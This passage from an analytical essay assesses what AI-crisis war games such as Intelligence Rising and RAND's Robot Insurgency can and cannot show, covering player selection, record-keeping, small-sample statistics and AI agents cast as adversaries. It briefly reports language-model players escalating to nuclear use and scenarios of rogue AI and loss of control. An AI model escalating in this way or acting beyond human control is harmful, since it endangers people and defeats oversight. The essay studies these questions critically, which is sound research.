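Several reports on AI 2027 left China out altogether. An article that ran on two large platforms, Sina Finance and The Paper, printed the scenario's timeline without any of the Chinese events. The post could not establish whether the writer, an editor or the state had removed them. It suggests watching such censorship for signs of official thinking, because a government that regarded AGI as a matter of national security might block foreign forecasts more consistently. AI 2027's website was still accessible in China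 without special software, even though the story includes a coup against the Party. Censors may not have bothered to block it, because the coverage had few readers and they prioritise material that could mobilise large numbers of people.

### Who else could play Beijing

Chinese participants could correct errors that Americans do not notice, such as portraying a committee as arguing too freely or a company as obeying too quickly. But serving officials may feel bound to follow official policy in the game, especially when Americans are recording what they say, and scholars who have never worked near the leadership may also have to guess at its reasoning.

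People from both countries already discuss such matters in unofficial dialogues. Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of talks between Brookings and a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing with laying the groundwork for a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden. The two leaders agreed that AI should never have the power to decide to launch a nuclear war. Brookings has an interest in claiming the credit, and neither side gave up much in the agreement. An exercise about AGI would be more delicate, because participants might have to reveal what would make their government attack.

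One way around this would be to swap roles. The Chinese participants would play Washington, the Americans would play Beijing, and each group would then point out the other's mistakes. Nobody would have to act out their own country's plans. An organiser could start with a crisis like Robot Insurgency, in which both countries are victims, and move to a race scenario only if that went well.

If Chinese participants are unavailable, specialists can form a red team, a group that plays the adversary, and taking that side can change what they notice. The Isegoria blog post *Why start a war with America when you might avoid one?* quotes an account of a game whose players debated how China could overcome the obstacles to attacking Taiwan. They came to doubt American planners' usual scenario of a huge landing and strikes on American bases, and discussed options that used much less force, such as a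 limited missile barrage followed by an ultimatum. But the players may all have learned about China from the same books and briefings, so their agreement would not show that they were right.

### AI systems cast as the adversary

Good red teams are also expensive and hard to assemble, which is one reason organisers have tried using AI instead. The most careful published evaluation concerns Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026), a report from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a November 2025 game with 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia over five turns, which covered about a day. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform inside Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

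The attachés recognised the AI's moves. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the United Nations, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage and began underwater operations that Russia could deny. The attachés then split over whether to keep pressing or hold back. The AI had quickly created the kind of difficulty that a red team should.

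Outside experts on Russia were less satisfied and found the AI too logical and measured, with no nuclear threats, no personal messages between leaders and no actions driven by anger or humiliation. Wolfe traces this partly to the prompt, which penalised escalation and required one unified Russian decision each turn. The prompt gave Putin's regime the greatest weight but did not describe his attitude to risk. In her words, it modelled Russia "as an institution rather than as a regime". She also suspects that language models tend towards reasoned consensus because of the texts they learn from.

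Using the same prompt with China in place of Russia would repeat both classic mistakes. Asking for a unified decision treats the state as a machine, and a model that defaults to the reasoning in Western strategy papers would portray Chinese leaders as thinking like the people who wrote them. Wolfe recommends a profile of the leader, a stated objective for each game and larger shifts in behaviour after events such as a humiliation. But a Western analyst would probably write Xi's profile. The advantage over a human player is that anyone could read and change the profile's assumptions.

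Red Kraken tested an AI agent in the role of Beijing. On 21 July 2026, members of two US House committees played Washington against the agent, which CSIS had trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The game was set during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Each side divided its tokens among ten targets and won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days. It then targeted logistics software and finally the data that AI systems use to schedule cargo, moving each time towards what the Americans had left exposed.

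CSIS considers the game proof that a trained agent can mimic Beijing effectively, but it reports no check by outside experts like the one in Wolfe's study. The agent adapted well, but a good player of any nationality would have done so under those rules. Its training also favours aggression, because a record of past operations includes what Chinese hackers did but not the attacks that Chinese leaders considered and rejected. The game was about where to attack, so the agent had no obvious chance to show restraint or propose a deal.

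Another difficulty is that nobody can yet explain why AI players escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, saw escalation, and concluded that its cause was unknown. If an AI playing China's leaders strikes first in a simulated AGI crisis, the organisers will want to know whether this came from Chinese doctrine, the scoring or the model's general tendencies. They could run the same agent with another country's doctrine and see whether its behaviour changes. They could also mix its decisions with those of American specialists and Chinese participants, remove the labels, and ask other China scholars which ones they find plausible.

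## What can and cannot be inferred from these games

In RAND's Robot Insurgency game, all four groups wished the United States already had a back channel to China on rogue AI. A reader could infer three things from this, each of which needs different evidence: that the United States lacked such a channel, that Americans who work on security tend to want one in this kind of crisis, or that a real president would turn to China for help.

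| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A problem exists | Washington has no channel to Beijing on rogue AI | One game may be enough to raise it, if somebody can confirm it outside the game |
| People of a certain kind tend to choose a certain way | American security officials want China's help against a rogue AI | Many groups of such people, and a comparison with groups facing a different version of the crisis |
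| States will behave this way | An American president would ask for China's help | Evidence from outside the game on how that government decides and how its rival would respond |

An official could check whether the channel exists without running another game. Establishing how officials tend to choose takes far more work, and even a perfect survey of them would not show whether the president would overrule them, whether agencies would delay, or how the rival would respond.

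A game's design can also affect which problems players notice. Identifying attackers is a real problem, but its prominence in a game depends on what the designers hide. Participants in Robot Insurgency, whose designers withheld the culprit's identity in the first turn, thought it crucial to find out who was behind the attack. The Naval War College's *Navy Private Sector Critical Infrastructure War Game Report* (2017) describes a game in which the organisers gave up some realism to explore other questions and told players who had carried out every attack. Those players had little reason to ask for better ways to identify attackers.

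### Who plays

Five of the 43 Intelligence Rising games took place at conferences, all run by the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members work on risks from AI. The conference games had 20 to 60 players each, while the others usually had eight to 12, so the conferences may have supplied between a fifth and a half of all the players.

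Existing groups arranged the other 38 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count seven think tanks or charities, seven university courses, six other training courses, six student groups, four AI companies, three academic groups, two insurance companies and three groups listed as "other". The list has no category for governments. Most groups heard of the game by word of mouth, and the players tended to be young, affluent and highly educated.

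A sample with many people who worry about AI can bias different results in different directions. Such people should be more willing than most to delay a dangerous system, so it is surprising that no team did so over imminent safety concerns. But they are also more likely to believe that advanced AI will determine who controls the future, which gives a trailing team a reason to attack. The games may therefore overstate how often politicians who have never thought about the subject would attack the front-runner.

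RAND's invitations also favoured people interested in AI. In one of the four runs of Robot Insurgency, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts and nobody had held a senior government post. In another, all 11 were current or former officials. Both groups wanted to cooperate with China, which suggests that the result does not depend on seniority. It could still depend on something both groups shared, such as nationality or a willingness to spend two hours on an exercise about AGI.

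### Who keeps the record

The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design the game, ran it, and wrote the paper about it with a fourth author who had not facilitated. As precautions, the fourth author led the review, and each facilitator listed his observations before they compared notes. But the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be.

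After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form rating the presence of 11 themes, including military action, espionage and agreements between states. Forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, the facilitators mostly relied on memory, and dramatic events such as a nuclear war are easier to remember than inconclusive talks. Publishing the ratings for those 17 games would be an easy way to improve the evidence, because it would replace words such as "few" and "common" with counts.

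RAND has dedicated notetakers but has not published results from all its games. Girven counted 52 runs in October 2025, and RAND later put the total in the hundreds. Its two largest published compilations, on loss of control and on economic disruption, cover 26 games each, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17. The reports on Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency, the AI-designed virus and Societal Warfare bring the sum to 102, but some games seem to appear in more than one report. If "hundreds" means at least 200, about half the games, and perhaps many more, are missing from these reports.

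Many of the unpublished sessions may have been for training, with no research notes to publish. But readers cannot tell whether the unpublished sessions had similar outcomes to the published ones. If organisers tend to write up the games with the most dramatic discussions, the published record will make players look more alarmed than they usually are.

Looking for patterns after the fact creates a similar problem. Suppose six groups play each of nine scenarios, RAND's notes cover ten yes-or-no questions per scenario, and every group's answer is a coin toss. All six groups would answer yes to one or two of the 90 questions by luck. An analyst who noticed only those answers would report a consensus that did not exist. Organisers can guard against this by writing down in advance which questions they will count.

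For its 2026 report on economic disruption, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the game notes, and researchers reviewed the result. This makes it easier to cover many games, but readers still need to know how many groups made each point and how many disagreed.

### What players sense they should say

Players often work out what lesson the organisers expect. Intelligence Rising is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Its designers made AI progress faster than they thought most likely so that players would conclude that it might be faster than they had expected. The fast pace also kept the world of the game politically familiar. When players leave more ready to believe in rapid change, this shows that the game had its intended effect, but it doesn't show that they are right.

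RAND's exercises have a less obvious version of this problem. The organisers are looking for capabilities and plans that the government lacks, so it is unsurprising that players in one scenario after another want them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in the virus game gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This ranking is more informative than the general finding that the government is unprepared, because players could have put something else first, while the format hardly allows the conclusion that the government is prepared.

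Low stakes also affect how players behave. A player may recommend sabotage more readily because they won't have to live through the retaliation, though one who wants to impress colleagues may be more cautious than a frightened official would be. Players do feel the stakes to some extent. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong describes a game in which China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea, all four with autonomous weapons. The designers had wondered whether machines could destroy each other without anyone caring, but she recalls that the first simulated human deaths "really raised the temperature".

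Players also have very little time. If 12 people share a two-hour exercise equally, each can speak for ten minutes at most, and briefings reduce that further. In Robot Insurgency, a week of scenario time passes between the two turns. In a real crisis, officials would spend that week checking intelligence, calling allies and reconsidering their decisions. A hasty recommendation in the game may therefore reflect the format more than how officials handle urgency.

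Funders' views can influence the results, but they probably affect the choice of subject more than the players' answers. A donor who worries about rogue AI is more likely to fund a game about it than one in which AI falls short of expectations. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, paid for the early research on Intelligence Rising. RAND's first AGI reports list donors with similar concerns, while its later reports on economic disruption and Societal Warfare mention only RAND's own resources, including unrestricted gifts. Both sets of reports recommend new capabilities and playbooks, which suggests that the format affects the recommendations more than the source of funding does.

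### What a handful of runs can establish

Even with perfectly chosen players and complete notes, a few runs leave a lot of room for chance. Something that never happens in *n* independent runs may still have a true rate above zero. The usual upper limit is the highest rate *p* that would leave at least a 5 per cent chance of never seeing it, found by solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For four runs, that limit is about 53 per cent, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. The same calculation gives the lowest plausible rate for something that happens every time.

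| Independent runs | If it never happened, the true rate could be as high as | If it always happened, the true rate could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 53% | 47% |
| 6 | 39% | 61% |
| 17 | 16% | 84% |
| 43 | 7% | 93% |

All four groups in Robot Insurgency wanted China's help, but this could happen even if slightly more than half of such groups would not want it. The pause held in the AI Futures Project's single Plan A run, but that could happen even if such pauses fail 19 times out of 20. The best-supported result is that no safety delays occurred in Intelligence Rising. If the facilitators' memories are right, such delays would probably occur in no more than 7 per cent of games.

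That limit assumes the 43 games were independent. Games with the same facilitator probably resembled one another, because he made similar rulings each time. If the 43 games contained only as much information as 18 independent ones, the limit would rise to 15 per cent. RAND's game also changed slightly between runs, so its four groups did not play exactly the same one.

These percentages also apply only to this game with players like these. If the facilitators ran Intelligence Rising another thousand times with similar groups, they could estimate the percentages much more precisely but would learn nothing more about how the Chinese Politburo would act.

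### The dispute over experimental war games

Some researchers think war-gamers should respond to these problems by running experiments. In *Next-generation wargames* (2018), Andrew Reddie and colleagues proposed using online games to collect large sets of human decisions that others could analyse and replicate. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* (2023), Goldblum and Reddie argued for controlled experiments, repeated many times, with players randomly assigned to different versions of a game.

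Researchers ran an experiment with SIGNAL, a game about nuclear weapons in which players receive cards for the capabilities they hold. By changing the cards, the researchers could test whether access to low-yield nuclear weapons made players more likely to use nuclear weapons. They found some support for this and published the manual so that others could repeat the experiment. Schneider and colleagues took a similar approach in their game about hacking a nuclear command network.

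Goldblum and Reddie accept that traditional games are good for teaching and exploration. They object to drawing general conclusions from one, because if a game is played only once, there is nothing to compare it with. They also worry that the organisers who decide the results of players' moves could steer a game towards whatever a sponsor wants to hear. Reddie (2024) adds that organisers often keep their data private and treat their designs as intellectual property.

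An experiment by League and Dawson shows why it matters to compare versions of a game, although their players were language models. The two countries in their border crisis avoided war in the first version, and again in the second, when one side had new tactical nuclear weapons. The models fired nuclear weapons only in the third version, where that side had orders to settle the dispute on its own terms. Anyone who had seen only the third version might have blamed the models or the weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they regard the result as a hypothesis. They also complain that most games presented as analytic have too few control runs and inadequate statistics.

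Intelligence Rising's organisers could run a similar comparison. One player in the Singapore game partly blamed the victory conditions for his risk-taking, so the organisers could remove those conditions for half the groups and see whether the runner-up still attacks.

Others value games for what an experiment may suppress. Peter Perla, whose *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) is a standard introduction to the field, is associated with the view that gaming is a subjective craft that produces insight more than proof. Smith and colleagues cite Edward Parson's 1996 essay *What Can You Learn from a Game?* when they argue for using games to explore poorly understood problems. An experimenter has to choose in advance which factor to vary, but the most useful result of a game about an AGI crisis may be a factor that nobody had considered.

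Wong likewise thinks a good game leads people to new insights. *It's Time to Rethink Our Wargames*, published in Inkstick, defends players who constantly escape the limits a scenario sets for them. This is annoying, but it may mean that real leaders would find those limits just as artificial, or that the important issue lies outside the scenario. In an experiment, the same behaviour makes groups harder to compare, as when teams without the hacking tool in Schneider and colleagues' game planned to use it anyway.

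The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly want to support different claims. One run of an open game with alert observers may be enough for discovery, but a claim about how people tend to choose requires comparisons and a larger sample. The harder problem for AGI games is recruiting enough experienced players. An online experiment can attract hundreds of players, but few of them will have advised a president, and the people who have are too busy to play dozens of times. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (2021) emphasises the ecological validity of war games, meaning how closely the setting resembles the one in which people really decide. Organisers could explore with small groups of officials first, then test the most important patterns on larger groups and check whether officials and other players differ.

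### Whether past games anticipated real crises

The most famous success of war gaming is the US Navy's preparation for war with Japan. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), Admiral Nimitz later said that games had anticipated nearly every aspect of the Pacific war. Between the world wars, naval officers also learned from games that aircraft carriers could operate independently of battleships. This advocacy group wants Congress to fund a new war-gaming centre, so it has a reason to emphasise successes. But it also reports that a deputy defence secretary in the 2010s found that the Pentagon's games no longer produced valuable new insights.

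The naval games had advantages that AGI games lack. Officers played them for two decades and kept changing the rules, scenarios and participants. They knew who the enemy would be, and they could observe real ships and aircraft between games.

CNAS (2022), an American think tank, says that pandemic games run in the years before COVID-19 often "eerily predicted" what followed. Many governments were still unprepared, so a game can describe a crisis well without helping anyone handle it.

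People also remember scenarios that came true more easily than those that did not. The nuclear attacks in RAND's 1993 study and the conflict with Iran in its 1995 game never happened. RAND did not offer these scenarios as forecasts, so they do not count as failed forecasts, just as a scenario that happens to come true does not count as a successful one. A fair test would list the games before the events and count how many matched.

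Gruetzemacher and colleagues judge that the technology tree they designed in 2020 for Intelligence Rising described AI progress reasonably well up to 2024. They had deliberately exaggerated the pace of progress, and it turned out to be closer to reality than their own estimates, so they were right partly by accident. They did not foresee the sudden popularity of ChatGPT, and their game gave the leading roles to large companies, while start-ups built many of the best products. These comparisons cover only technology and business, and nobody can yet judge whether players decided realistically about attacking the front-runner, because no government has faced that choice.

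### A checklist for a reported result

- **The claim:** Does the result suggest that a problem exists, that people like the players tend to choose this way, or that states will?
- **The count:** How many independent groups played, how many of them did it, and how many other games has the organiser not reported?
- **The players:** How did the organisers find them, and would their views make this result more likely or less?
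- **The design:** Did the rules, the briefing, the AI's assumed abilities or the portrayal of China make this outcome hard to avoid?
- **The comparison:** Has anyone run a version without the feature that supposedly caused the result?
- **The record:** Who made the rulings, took the notes and paid for the game, and can outsiders see the rules and the data?
- **Outside evidence:** Does anything other than a game, such as a past crisis or an official plan, point the same way?
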